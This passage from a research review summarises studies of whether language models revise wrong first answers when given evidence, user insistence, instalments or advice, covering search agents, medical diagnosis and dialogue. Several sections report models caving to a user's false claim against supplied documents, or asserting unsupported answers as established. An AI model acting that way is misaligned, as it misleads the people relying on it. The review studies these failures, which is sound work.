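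Nemotron almost never abstained. With neutral text or partial evidence, it gave an answer about 99% of the time, and after a confident wrong first answer, it usually repeated that answer.

### Where Nemotron's 16.1 points come from

Nemotron answered the same 523 questions in two runs, both with the full evidence. It got 383 right with no earlier answer in the conversation, and 299 right when the conversation contained a confident wrong answer. In the run with the wrong answer, it missed 102 of those 383 and correctly answered 18 of the 140 it had missed in the other run. The net loss was 84 questions, or 16.1 percentage points (95% interval 12.2 to 19.9).

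A split of 102 to 18 is far too uneven to be sampling noise. Gemma and gpt-oss also had more losses than gains (7 to 1 and 17 to 7), but the differences amount to only 1.1 and 2.0 points.

Nemotron's persistence rate of 27.5% is higher than its loss of 16.1 points mostly because the persistence rate includes questions the model also got wrong in the control. Nemotron repeated its wrong answer on about 144 questions, of which it had answered 82 correctly in the control and about 62 incorrectly. On those 62, the earlier answer may have determined which error the model made, but it did not replace a correct answer.

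When the user insisted, Nemotron lost 179 right answers and gained 7, a net loss of 32.9 points. gpt-oss lost 67 and gained 5, a net loss of 12.6 points.

Each model had its own set of questions, and Nemotron's may have been harder, so Pagadala and colleagues also compared the models on 122 questions that all four shared. On these, Nemotron repeated a confident wrong first answer 25 times, against four for Qwen3.5, three for gpt-oss and one for Gemma. The wrong answers still differed from model to model, and Nemotron's may have been more plausible, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

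Nemotron's weakness may also depend on how well it can use the evidence. In a smaller study on nine of the questions, Pagadala and colleagues replaced the long mix of passages with short excerpts that another model had checked. Five models read these excerpts after a hedged wrong guess, and none repeated the guess in 90 responses. On 17 further questions, Nemotron answered correctly 31 times out of 34 both with and without the guess, compared with 73.2% in the main control, so the excerpts were much easier for it. However, the smaller study used only the hedged wording, and Nemotron had repeated hedged guesses on just 7.5% of questions in the main experiment. Nobody has tested whether clear excerpts would also stop it from repeating wrong answers that were worded confidently.

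In the extension of this smaller study, one response out of 66 repeated the wrong guess. Qwen3.5 had to name the author of a university article that quotes a certain researcher. The excerpts named the author and included a biography of the researcher that omitted the researcher's name. Qwen3.5 matched the biography to the person it had guessed. It identified a mismatch between the institutions, but attributed this to bad phrasing in the question and repeated its original guess.

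### Repeating the error or declining to answer

Nemotron and gpt-oss both lost accuracy when the user insisted, but they failed in different ways. Of the 179 right answers that Nemotron lost, 166 changed to the user's wrong answer. Of the 67 that gpt-oss lost, 34 became abstentions, 19 changed to the user's answer, 12 became some other error, and two became responses with no single answer. The difference is considerable for someone who relies on the answer, because Nemotron usually gave a false answer that the supplied documents contradicted, while gpt-oss more often abstained when it could have answered correctly.

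The cause of these losses is unclear because the insisting version changes the speaker, the wording and the request together. The user claims to be certain and also asks for confirmation. If the model replies that it can't confirm the claim, that counts as abstaining, though it is a fairly reasonable reply to "Please confirm it". The 12.6 points for gpt-oss therefore do not measure social pressure alone. In separate search runs, where the researchers gave the user and the model the same hedged sentence, the difference between speakers averaged zero, though it was +7 points for Qwen3.5 and −7 for Nemotron.

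Scoring errors can also create a false effect of this kind. In a side experiment with a small Qwen model, the scoring software marked 154 of 400 responses right when the conversation contained no wrong guess and 0 of 400 when it contained one. Every response marked wrong gave the right answer, followed by a source label that the prompt had asked for. With the labels removed, all 800 were right. The model had added the label more often after a wrong guess, which produced the 38.5-point difference in scores.

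The main results are better supported. Two judge models agreed on 94.4% of the sampled labels, and no model was the sole judge of its own answers. Plain text matching gives losses under insistence of 30.8 points for Nemotron and 11.0 for gpt-oss, close to the judges' figures.

### Replayed answers and live claims

A one-sentence replay of a model's answer may well understate how firmly the model holds an answer it has just reasoned its way to, because the replay leaves out the reasoning. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) suggests that this reasoning matters. In its experiment, a bare note naming the right answer corrected 80.2% of a model's errors when the conversation contained no earlier turn, but only 23.3% when it contained the model's own reasoning and answer. Adding a correct argument to the note raised the 23.3% to 71.4%. Documents resemble the argument more than the bare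 note, so one shouldn't expect correction rates with full evidence to fall as low as 23%.

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, used unsupported claims that a model made unprompted, rather than planting an answer. Qwen3-32B saw a table of five candidates and had to say whether exactly one qualified. One relevant entry was missing, but the model could look it up with a single tool call. The instructions defined a missing entry as "unknown", not "no".

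In one case, a candidate needed "yes" in three fields to qualify. Lucas had all three, while Emma had two and a missing entry. The model recognised that a "yes" in Emma's missing field would mean two people qualified. It then reasoned that Emma shouldn't count because it could not confirm her, and it declared Lucas the established answer without looking up her entry.

To identify such claims, a program filled the gap with each possible value and checked whether the right answer changed. If it did, any definite answer was unsupported, even one that happened to be right. Qwen3-32B made 33 unsupported claims in 512 responses. Bronder restored each conversation exactly as it stood when the claim occurred and continued it in three ways:

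| Tool's reply | Correct response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emma's entry is "yes" | Withdraw the claim about Lucas | 33 of 33 withdrawn |
| Emma's entry is "no" | Keep the claim about Lucas | 33 of 33 kept |
| No value supplied | Withdraw the claim, which is still unsupported | 0 of 33 withdrawn |

The middle column uses the Lucas case, and the counts cover all 33. The three replies differed only in a one-character code, whose meaning the prompt had explained. Bronder changed the codes' meanings from task to task, so the model could not succeed by always backing down in response to a particular letter.

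The model corrected every claim that the evidence refuted and kept every claim that the evidence supported. With only 33 cases, the statistical bounds allow a true correction rate as low as 91% and a corruption rate as high as 9%. The uninformative reply was a control for the effect of a second try, and another turn alone changed nothing.

In a separate set of 64 cases, Bronder had a program look up the missing entry whenever the model made an unsupported claim. The model had made 21 such claims, 10 wrong and 11 right by luck. After the look-up, it corrected all 10 and kept all 11, and its score rose from 54 to 64 out of 64. Acting only on wrong answers would have required knowing the right ones in advance.

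These conditions are much easier than working from 3,000 words of web text. A single entry determines the answer, and the right revision is always a change to "not established", so the model never has to work out a new answer. The failure was also erratic, since 29 of the 31 prompts that produced it did so under only one of two random seeds. When Bronder ran Gemma 4 on the same tasks, it looked up the missing entry all 512 times. This left no unsupported claims to correct, so its correction rate is undefined.

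### Finding, reading, revising and finishing

Qwen3-32B could have retrieved the decisive fact with one call but did not. A search agent working through a large collection can also fail in other ways, only some of which involve failing to revise an answer.

| Failure | What happens | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | No page with the answer appears in the search results | Queries, index, ranking |
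| Reading | The page appears, but the decisive passage never reaches the model | Which pages the agent opens, how the system cuts them up |
| Revising | The model has the passage and still repeats its error, makes a new one or abstains | The model's use of evidence, the wording of the earlier answer |
| Finishing | The model has the passage but never delivers an answer | Search limits, stopping rules, answer format |

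Pagadala and colleagues separated these failures by letting Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search the collection themselves. A search returned five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview. The model could open any page listed, and after 20 rounds it had to answer without further searching.

On 100 questions, adding a hedged wrong guess to the conversation raised the share of final answers that matched it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Most of the agents that gave the wrong guess had probably never seen the evidence that should have changed their answer, although a preview or another document may have contained some of it. None of the 21 Nemotron runs had found a gold page. Eight of the 10 Qwen3.5 runs had found one, but only three had opened it. A simple before-and-after test would count all of these runs as failures to revise.

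The wrong guess did not clearly lower accuracy either. Qwen3.5 fell from 29% to 26% and Nemotron rose from 13% to 19%, while a plain rerun of Qwen3.5 differed by four points. When agents fail this often anyway, a wrong guess may mainly affect which wrong answer they give.

#### Failing to find

An early guess can also keep a model from finding the evidence it needs. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe a run in which GLM 5.1 had to identify a state from clues about its capitol, population growth and border. The model misread the border clue as pointing abroad, came up with Uttarakhand in India on its own, made the other clues fit that guess, and answered with a Himalayan bird. The correct state was Idaho, and the correct answer was the mountain bluebird.

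Accuracy on this benchmark depends heavily on finding the right page. Liu and colleagues ran six open-weight agents on all 830 questions. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others did not. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. For five of the six agents, more than half of all errors came from runs that never found a gold document.

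Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a user's wrong hypothesis keeps an agent from finding evidence against it. They built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents and compared the same agent's searches with and without the hypothesis. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the hypothesis reduced the share of runs in which opposing evidence appeared by 55.5 points and accuracy by 43.5 points. With GLM-5, opposing evidence appeared just as often as before, but accuracy still fell by 21.2 points, so the error arose later, in reading the evidence or revising the answer. They tested ten models, including several API models, which the open-weight studies leave out.

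#### Failing to read

Better search results help only if the agent opens them. When Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from five to 20, with the wrong guess still in the conversation, the agents' searches returned 8.6 points more of the gold documents. The agents did not open gold documents any more often, and accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

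The researchers then tried more direct interventions on a smaller set of questions, 25 for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In some runs they placed a gold page at the top of the first results. In others they added either the decisive passage or, for comparison, a neutral passage to the agent's instructions. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals, and combines runs with and without the wrong guess.

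| Comparison | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Gold page placed first, against unaided search | +22.0 (6.0 to 38.0) | +10.0 (−4.1 to 25.0) |
| Decisive passage delivered, against unaided search | +57.1 (42.6 to 70.0) | +26.0 (10.0 to 42.0) |
| Decisive passage delivered, against gold page placed first | +34.7 (16.3 to 53.2) | +18.0 (0.0 to 36.5) |
| Decisive passage delivered, against neutral passage | +51.0 (35.4 to 66.0) | +22.4 (7.7 to 40.0) |

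Even when a gold page was ranked first, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. This is why giving them the passage helped much more than ranking it first.

How much this matters depends on the length of the previews. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested also opened few pages, typically one to three per question, but their previews ran to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Chen and colleagues found that for 86.5% of the questions, the first 512 tokens of at least one gold document contain the answer. An agent with previews that long can often read the answer without opening a page, while an agent with 500-character previews has to open one.

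#### Failing to revise or to finish

When given the decisive passage, Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 23 of 25 runs without the wrong guess and in 21 of 25 with it. Nemotron did badly even without the guess, answering correctly in 12 of 26 runs, compared with 9 of 26 with it. The wrong guess therefore made little difference to either agent, though it was hedged and the test covered few questions.

Nemotron often failed because it never gave a final answer. In 19 of the 51 completed runs with the decisive passage, it kept searching until its 20 rounds ran out, even though it had the passage from the start, and then returned an empty response when asked for a final answer. In another six runs the scorer could not read an answer, though four of these contained the right answer in bold type, which the scorer didn't accept. When Nemotron gave a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26. Given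 the same passages with no search tool, it was right 93 times out of 104.

Right-or-wrong scoring hides this failure because it counts both a repeated error and an empty response as wrong. Tongyi DeepResearch, one agent in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, got 47.8% of the questions wrong, but 38.0% of its runs ended without an answer, mostly because it had filled its context window. Leaving out unfinished runs also cuts the share of Kimi K2.6's errors that come from failing to find a gold document, from 48.0% to 24.4%.

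Agents also fail by mismanaging the answers they are considering. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had annotators assign one root cause to each of 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models, and this was the most common, at 27.2%. The study included only failures that the annotators could explain from the record of the run, so the figure may not hold for failed searches in general.

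Whether an agent finishes also depends on its settings. In tests by Liu and colleagues, which allowed up to 128 turns, Qwen3.5 left only 1.3% of its runs unfinished. In the intervention runs by Pagadala and colleagues, with 20 rounds, shorter outputs and extended reasoning switched off, it gave no readable answer in 50 of 199 runs. It is unclear whether a larger budget would have helped Nemotron, which had the passage before its first search. A stopping rule might have helped. *HALT* (2026) describes one that ends the search once the evidence covers each expected step of the reasoning. The rule reduced redundant searching with little loss of accuracy, but it was tested only on small models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

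## What happens when the evidence arrives in instalments?

In a two-stage test, the full evidence arrives all at once, but a patient's test results or a user's explanations usually come bit by bit. Some researchers therefore split the evidence into instalments and let the model answer after each one. By the last instalment, the model has received the same information as in a single full prompt.

In the Wilder case, the evidence could come in four instalments: he directed the film, he was born in Sucha when it was part of Austria-Hungary, he spent much of his youth in Vienna, and Sucha is now in Poland. A model might answer "Austria" after the first, repeat it twice and change to "Poland" after the fourth. A two-stage test would record only the first and last of these answers, while a test in instalments also shows how long the error lasted and which fact preceded the correction. If the model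 is allowed to wait instead of answering, researchers can also see when it first answers and whether it had enough evidence by then. A test that forces a first answer can measure whether a model fails to revise, but not whether it answers too soon.

Results from tests with more instalments are harder to compare with two-stage results, because each instalment gives the model another chance to drop a right answer. Suppose that chance is 5% each time. The model then has a 95% chance of keeping a right first answer in a two-stage test, but only about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of keeping it through all four later instalments of a five-step test. It can therefore look less stable in the longer test without behaving any differently.

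### Order and recency can imitate anchoring

A more serious problem is that models may give extra weight to whatever they read first or last. With the facts in the order above, a model that simply names the last place it read about would end on "Poland" and seem to have corrected itself. If the fact about Vienna came last, the same model would end on "Austria" and seem anchored to its first answer, even though that answer had no influence in either case.

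Length varies too, because each instalment pushes the first answer further back. Several comparisons can help to separate these effects.

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same instalments, with and without the model's earlier answers in its context | The earlier answers influence the later ones |
| Same instalments, with the question asked at the start or only at the end | Answering early has a cost, or the position of the question matters |
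| Same facts in a different order, with no earlier answers | Order or recency matters |
| Same facts in the same order, in one message or in several | Splitting the evidence matters |

Only the first comparison isolates the effect of the first answer. The medical and dialogue studies below mostly make the other comparisons, so they show more about how models handle incoming evidence than about whether models stick to their own answers.

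### Triage: later evidence that doesn't help

In an emergency department, a triage nurse decides how urgently each patient needs care. Their conversation starts with the chief complaint, the patient's reason for coming. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models judge urgency better as this conversation goes on.

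The study used 425 conversations that language models generated from hospital records and another 50 that clinicians wrote. The models being tested assigned an urgency level from 1 to 5 at five checkpoints. The first came after four turns, which cover the chief complaint, and the others after each further quarter of the conversation. The table shows agreement with the correct level on the generated conversations. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Large errors count for more than small ones.

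| Model | Hospital record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |

No model clearly improved after the first four turns, and the two Qwen models got significantly worse. Scores were generally higher on the clinicians' conversations but did not change significantly. However, 50 conversations are too few to rule out a moderate gain. Turning on the models' reasoning modes did not produce a gain from later evidence either.

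The generated conversations contained the evidence needed to judge the correct level. Three emergency clinicians read 50 of them and could choose when to commit to an answer. They mostly waited longer than the models did, and their agreement with the correct level was between 0.887 and 0.943. The best model, which was also free to wait, scored 0.295 on these conversations.

Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the chief complaint, but their study doesn't test self-correction. Each checkpoint was a separate prompt that contained no earlier label, so the models had no first answer to keep or revise. The last checkpoint gave the models the whole conversation at once, so it works as a fresh full-evidence control, and the models did badly there too.

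The models could still have been anchored to the complaint itself because they read it first. Srirag and colleagues edited the conversations in several ways to separate the effect of the complaint's content from that of its position. The next table shows how three of these edits changed agreement when the model read the whole conversation.

| Model | Turns shuffled | Complaint moved to the end | Complaint deleted |
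|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.025 | −0.018 | −0.019 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.009 | −0.003 | −0.022 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.001 | +0.013 | −0.010 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.016 | −0.034 | −0.089 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −0.016 | −0.020 | −0.040 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | +0.018 | −0.026 | −0.062 |

None of the changes in the first two columns differs significantly from zero, so the position of the complaint hardly mattered once the model had all the evidence. Its content mattered somewhat more, since deleting it significantly lowered agreement for the smaller Gemma model and both Qwen models, though all three kept most of their original score. Shuffling had a large effect at the first checkpoint, but there it also replaced the complaint with other material, so the model was judging from different information.

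Deleting the first half of the turns after the complaint changed agreement on the whole conversation by at most 0.011. The models seem to reach about the same result from almost any large part of the conversation. Their predictions cluster at levels 2 and 3, and the models agree with one another more than with the correct answer. This looks more like a rough estimate that further detail doesn't improve than like anchoring on the complaint.

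The later turns did affect the models, however, and moved the four open-weight ones further from the right answer. Srirag and colleagues measured the probability that these four gave to the correct level at each checkpoint. By the last checkpoint, its typical value had fallen to between a half and a sixth of what it was at the first.

### Early diagnoses that the model can revise

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, come closer to a two-stage test. They split 1,035 cases from medical question sets into instalments and gave them to 11 models. In one version, the model saw the question and the possible answers at the start. They told it to wait until it had enough information, but it could answer at any point and change its answer later. Because this was one continuing conversation, its earlier answers presumably stayed in view. In the other version,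 the model got the same instalments but saw the question only at the end.

Many models answered before all the evidence had arrived. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, answered 99.9% of the cases after seeing only the question and the options, before any facts about the patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.7% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 5.9%. GPT-5-mini still tended to answer early. Fang and colleagues report that more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, in an analysis they illustrate with this model.

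They also report that, in the commercial models, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by up to 10.6 to 1. This ratio partly reflects how many first answers were wrong. On MedQA, the largest question set, GPT-5-mini changed from wrong to right in 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%. Its first answer was wrong in 23.5% of cases, so its correction rate was about 85% (20.0/23.5) and its corruption rate was about 2% (1.7/76.5).

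The table gives these rates for six models that nearly always reached a final answer on MedQA. The last two columns are calculated in the same way from the figures that Fang and colleagues report. All numbers are percentages.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Right when asked only at the end | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 85 | 2 |
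| o4-mini | 76.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 80 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 80 | 6 |
| Med42-70B | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 56 | 11 |
| Med42-8B | 38.7 | 48.9 | 62.5 | 32 | 25 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1 | 29.4 | 39.0 | 26 | 62 |

Answering early did little lasting harm to the first three models in the table. Their final answers were about as accurate as when they saw the question only at the end. Fang and colleagues conclude that early answering is the main cause of poor results in multi-turn diagnosis. That is true of the first answers, which are often wrong because the model has seen little of the case, and these errors matter if someone acts on them.

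The other three models finished about 10 to 14 points lower than when they saw the question only at the end. Their early answers may have held them back. The question and options were also much further from the end of the conversation, where a weak model may lose track of them. OLMo-2-7B dropped 62% of its correct first answers, so it seems unstable rather than anchored to what it first said.

Abstentions complicate comparisons with the remaining models. MedGemma-27B gave no final answer in 50.3% of the MedQA cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave none in 21.7%. Their final scores of 76.4% and 93.2% apply only to the cases they answered.

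#### Do laboratory results trigger early answers?

Fang and colleagues also changed the turn at which the laboratory results appeared in 249 cases, to see whether the results prompt an answer. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the same turn as the results in 75.0% of cases when they appeared at turn 2 of 10, 13.9% when they appeared at turn 5, and 8.3% when they appeared at turn 10.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the delay, because a model that has answered by turn 4 can't give its first answer at turn 5, whatever that turn contains. A clearer test would compare how often the model answers at turn 2 when that turn contains laboratory results with how often it answers then when the turn contains something else. Still, 75.0% is high for such an early turn, and the figure was higher for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests (88.0%) than for others (45.5%).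 A model that answers when it sees these results may be responding to how informative they are, or may have learned that such results usually settle a case.

### Early diagnoses that the model cannot take back

A third medical study, *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), makes the first answer final. Its 1,050 cases come from published case reports. The model chooses among ten diagnoses and receives one observation at a time, about 26 per case on average. After each observation, it either waits or submits a diagnosis, which ends the case.

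For every case, Feng and colleagues marked the earliest turn at which the evidence rules out all diagnoses but one. They included a case only if three other language models agreed on exactly the same turn. This makes the marked turns more reliable but probably also favours cases in which one finding is unusually decisive.

All nine models sometimes submitted a diagnosis before that turn, in anywhere from 15.8% of cases (Kimi-K2.5) to 99.1% (Qwen3-8B). Switching on reasoning made this worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash submitted too early in 24.6% of cases without reasoning and 97.3% with it, and the accuracy of its submitted diagnoses fell from 70.5% to 28.5%.

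Feng and colleagues then took the cases in which a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early and showed it the evidence up to the decisive finding. The right diagnosis now ranked first among the ten in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model.

This rate measures fresh judgement rather than self-correction, because the researchers put the evidence and the list of diagnoses into a new context and left out the diagnosis the model had submitted. It shows that the models could often reach the right answer from evidence they had missed by stopping when they did. It does not show whether they would have done so with their own wrong diagnosis in front of them.

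The same is true of a second experiment, in which the researchers reran the cases in which the model had diagnosed early, whether rightly or wrongly, and blocked any submission before the decisive finding. They removed the blocked diagnosis from the conversation and gave the model the next observation. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 10.4% to 55.6% on 1,041 cases, and Kimi-K2.5 from 45.8% to 79.5% on 166.

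Feng and colleagues did not run the blocked cases with the early diagnosis left in the conversation, so the gain shows only the value of waiting for more evidence. In the first experiment, the right diagnosis did not rank first in 21.6% to 50.8% of the cases where the early diagnosis was wrong, even when the model was given the decisive evidence without its earlier answer, which gives a rough idea of how many errors anchoring could not explain.

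#### How much does the order matter?

Feng and colleagues also shuffled the observations that came before the decisive finding. This changed the final outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, including cases in which the model submitted a diagnosis under one order but not the other.

Some of this is ordinary instability, since reassigning only the letters A to J that labelled the ten diagnoses changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. The order effect was also smaller when both runs in a pair reached the decisive finding, with outcomes differing in only 3.6% to 20.6% of those pairs. These pairs are a selected group, but the drop suggests that order often affects the outcome by changing when the model stops.

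Early evidence can also affect a model's final judgement when the model has given no earlier answer. Feng and colleagues added an early observation that pointed to a wrong diagnosis to 318 cases, in a weak version and a strong version. In conversations with no earlier diagnosis or decision to wait, the probability of that diagnosis after all the evidence had arrived was between 4.4 and 12.5 percentage points higher with the strong version. The misleading observation was still in the context and still relevant, but the later evidence should have outweighed it in both versions. If the model had also named the wrong diagnosis early on, a researcher might easily have attributed the effect of the evidence to that answer.

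### Clarifications in dialogue

In conversation, a late instalment often explains what the user meant. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clarification Is Not Correction* that models often respond by patching a draft when they should start again. In their example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes that this is a board meeting. The user then explains that it is an engineering review of a failed launch. The assistant adds the technical causes, but the memo still reads as if it were written for a board.

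The tests ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, mainly on 290 tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each task had three versions with equivalent information. One gave the full request at once, one gave the clarification first, and one gave the ambiguous request first. The table shows the share of final responses that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged to have met the clarified request.

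| Model | Full request | Clarified first | Ambiguous first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

Splitting the request lowered success by 4.2 and 6.9 points even when the clarification came first. Putting the ambiguous request first lowered it by a further 7.2 and 9.7 points. About 40% of the total loss therefore comes from splitting the request rather than from a misleading start.

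The remaining difference is consistent with the model forming an early interpretation and not fully abandoning it. Lin and colleagues call the result an initial sign and say they can't fully separate it from the effects of recency, the position of text in the prompt or general trouble following instructions.

A simple recency effect would predict the opposite result. In the ambiguous-first version the clarification comes last, so a model that gave most weight to its latest instruction should do well. But the order also changes how far the original request and its details are from the response. Lin and colleagues do not say clearly whether the model had to write something before the clarification arrived. If it didn't, there was no first answer, and the effect must come from how the model reads an ambiguous request followed by an explanation.

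Traces of the abandoned interpretation in the responses would be more direct evidence. Lin and colleagues found the most traces in coding, where an early assumption can shape the whole structure of a program. Coding also had the lowest success rate in the ambiguous-first version, at 24.4%, compared with 69.3% for writing. But coding may simply have been harder, since these figures don't include the success rate for each kind of task when the full request was given at the start. Across all tasks, the traces did not consistently increase when the ambiguous request came first.

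In a small follow-up, an explicit instruction to discard earlier assumptions and rebuild raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed the measured traces. The percentages are consistent with 40 trials per condition. If that was the sample size, the gain is four more successes and could easily be chance.

### When instalments beat the full evidence

In the results so far, instalments have seemed harmless at best. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) found that they helped in chemistry. RAG, or "retrieval-augmented generation", means answering from fetched documents. The study concentrated on questions that the models could not answer from memory and that took up to four steps of reasoning. In one condition, each of 11 models received all the paragraphs needed for the answer at once, and no irrelevant ones. In the other, each model had to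 search for the evidence in stages, forming a working hypothesis and refining it with each search.

Searching in stages was more accurate, by up to 25.6 percentage points, even though the model could miss evidence that the other condition always supplied. Astaraki and colleagues attribute this partly to models correcting mistaken early hypotheses. The higher accuracy does not show how often that happened, because a model could also gain without ever forming a wrong hypothesis. Astaraki and colleagues also describe runs in which a model based the rest of its search on an irrelevant fact, so some early errors persisted.

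Several differences could reconcile this result with the others. One is that the staged condition gives the model several rounds in which to reason, while the other asks for an answer from a single prompt. The gains were largest for models without special training in reasoning, as one would expect if the extra rounds caused much of the improvement. Astaraki and colleagues also mention that staging can keep the context from being overloaded, but this seems less likely to explain much here, since the ideal evidence for a four-step question came to only about 750 tokens.

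The studies also differ in who chooses the next instalment. In the chemistry study, the model searches for what it needs next, so it tends to find documents that answer its latest question. In the medical studies, the observations come in a fixed order. The chemistry model may therefore find evidence against a wrong hypothesis sooner, provided that it doesn't base its whole search on that hypothesis. The search for the state bird, in which GLM 5.1 made the other clues fit an early guess, shows how this can go wrong.

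The role of the early answer differs too. A working hypothesis in a search is openly provisional and meant to guide the next step. In the study by Feng and colleagues, an early diagnosis ended the case, so no later evidence could help. Fang and colleagues let models answer early and then revise, and the stronger models recovered almost fully. On this reading, the harm comes mostly from stopping early or using the evidence badly, and less from the early wrong answer itself.

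That reading is plausible but untested. A direct test could use the chemistry questions and give the model the ideal paragraphs one at a time, with a round of reasoning after each. The researchers would keep the model's earlier hypotheses in its context in one condition and delete them in the other. Comparing both conditions with the single full prompt would show how much of the gain comes from the extra rounds, and comparing them with each other would show whether the earlier hypotheses help or hurt.

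## Why do models keep a first answer, and what makes them revise it?

Researchers have deleted a model's earlier answers from its context to see how they affect its later ones. They have also changed who appears to have written the first answer, which facts the model can still see when a correction arrives, and how much of the reasoning behind the answer remains. If a single change makes a model revise more often, that change is a clue to why the model kept its answer and may also be a remedy. However, most of these experiments did not supply full evidence at the second stage, so a remedy that works in them may have less effect in a two-stage test, or may not be needed there.

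### Showing or hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They recorded the model's choice and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. They then asked each question again, adding advice that supposedly came from another language model.

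The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The advice agreed with that answer, opposed it or was blank, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as a figure from 50% (chance) to 100%. The adviser was fictional, and the researchers set the advice to fit each condition.

The table shows how often the second answer differed from the first. The 12% is calculated from the other figures.

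| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% |
| Opposes | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

When the first answer is hidden and the advice is blank, the model is answering the same question again, so the 12% mostly reflects randomness and small differences in the prompt. Showing the answer removed this variation. It also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the prompt contained no new information about the city.

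#### Stubborn and easily swayed

The same model gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose that it is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.56

so it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, however, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, on average. In this example, that would take its confidence down to about 27%, and it would switch. Agreeing advice moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

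An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two possible answers provides no information. Yet when Gemma's first answer was hidden and such an adviser disagreed with it, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. For an adviser who was right 60% of the time, the threshold was 92%.

A model can therefore be too slow to change its answer unprompted and too quick to change it when contradicted. Seeing its own answer makes it overconfident, while an explicit contradiction lowers its confidence too far. These two errors nearly cancelled out in Gemma, whose final confidence was only 0.09 above the ideal when its answer was visible and the advice opposed that answer. GPT-4o reacted more strongly to opposition, changing 83.8% of its visible answers after opposing advice, compared with 0.7% after blank advice.

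A model that switches answers more often doesn't necessarily correct more errors. About three-quarters of Gemma's first answers were right, and the fictitious adviser opposed right and wrong ones alike. If Gemma had been equally likely to abandon either kind, opposing advice would have cut its accuracy from 75% to about 55% when its first answer was visible, and to about 33% when it was hidden. The real drop was probably smaller, because Gemma was less likely to change answers it was confident in. Still, its tendency to keep its first answer protected its accuracy somewhat here, and hiding the answer would have been a poor way to correct that tendency.

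#### Why a visible answer has this effect

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for why a model keeps its first answer, one being that it copies the answer it sees. They gave the model a task it always gets right, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own right ones, so it was not just copying.

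Another explanation is that a model relies more on text in its context than on its memory. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the first answer were in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when its first answer was shown (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). This test is the closest the study comes to giving the model full evidence, but the model had that evidence from the start. It also got only 76% of the questions right, so it was not using the list reliably.

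The remaining explanation is that seeing the answer affects the model because the model treats it as its own. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different language model, the effect disappeared, and Gemma changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of those it could not.

### Changing who appears to have written it

A chat model reads a conversation as text with labels that mark which parts came from the user, the model itself, or a tool such as a calculator. Researchers can therefore put the same words under different labels and see whether the model treats them differently.

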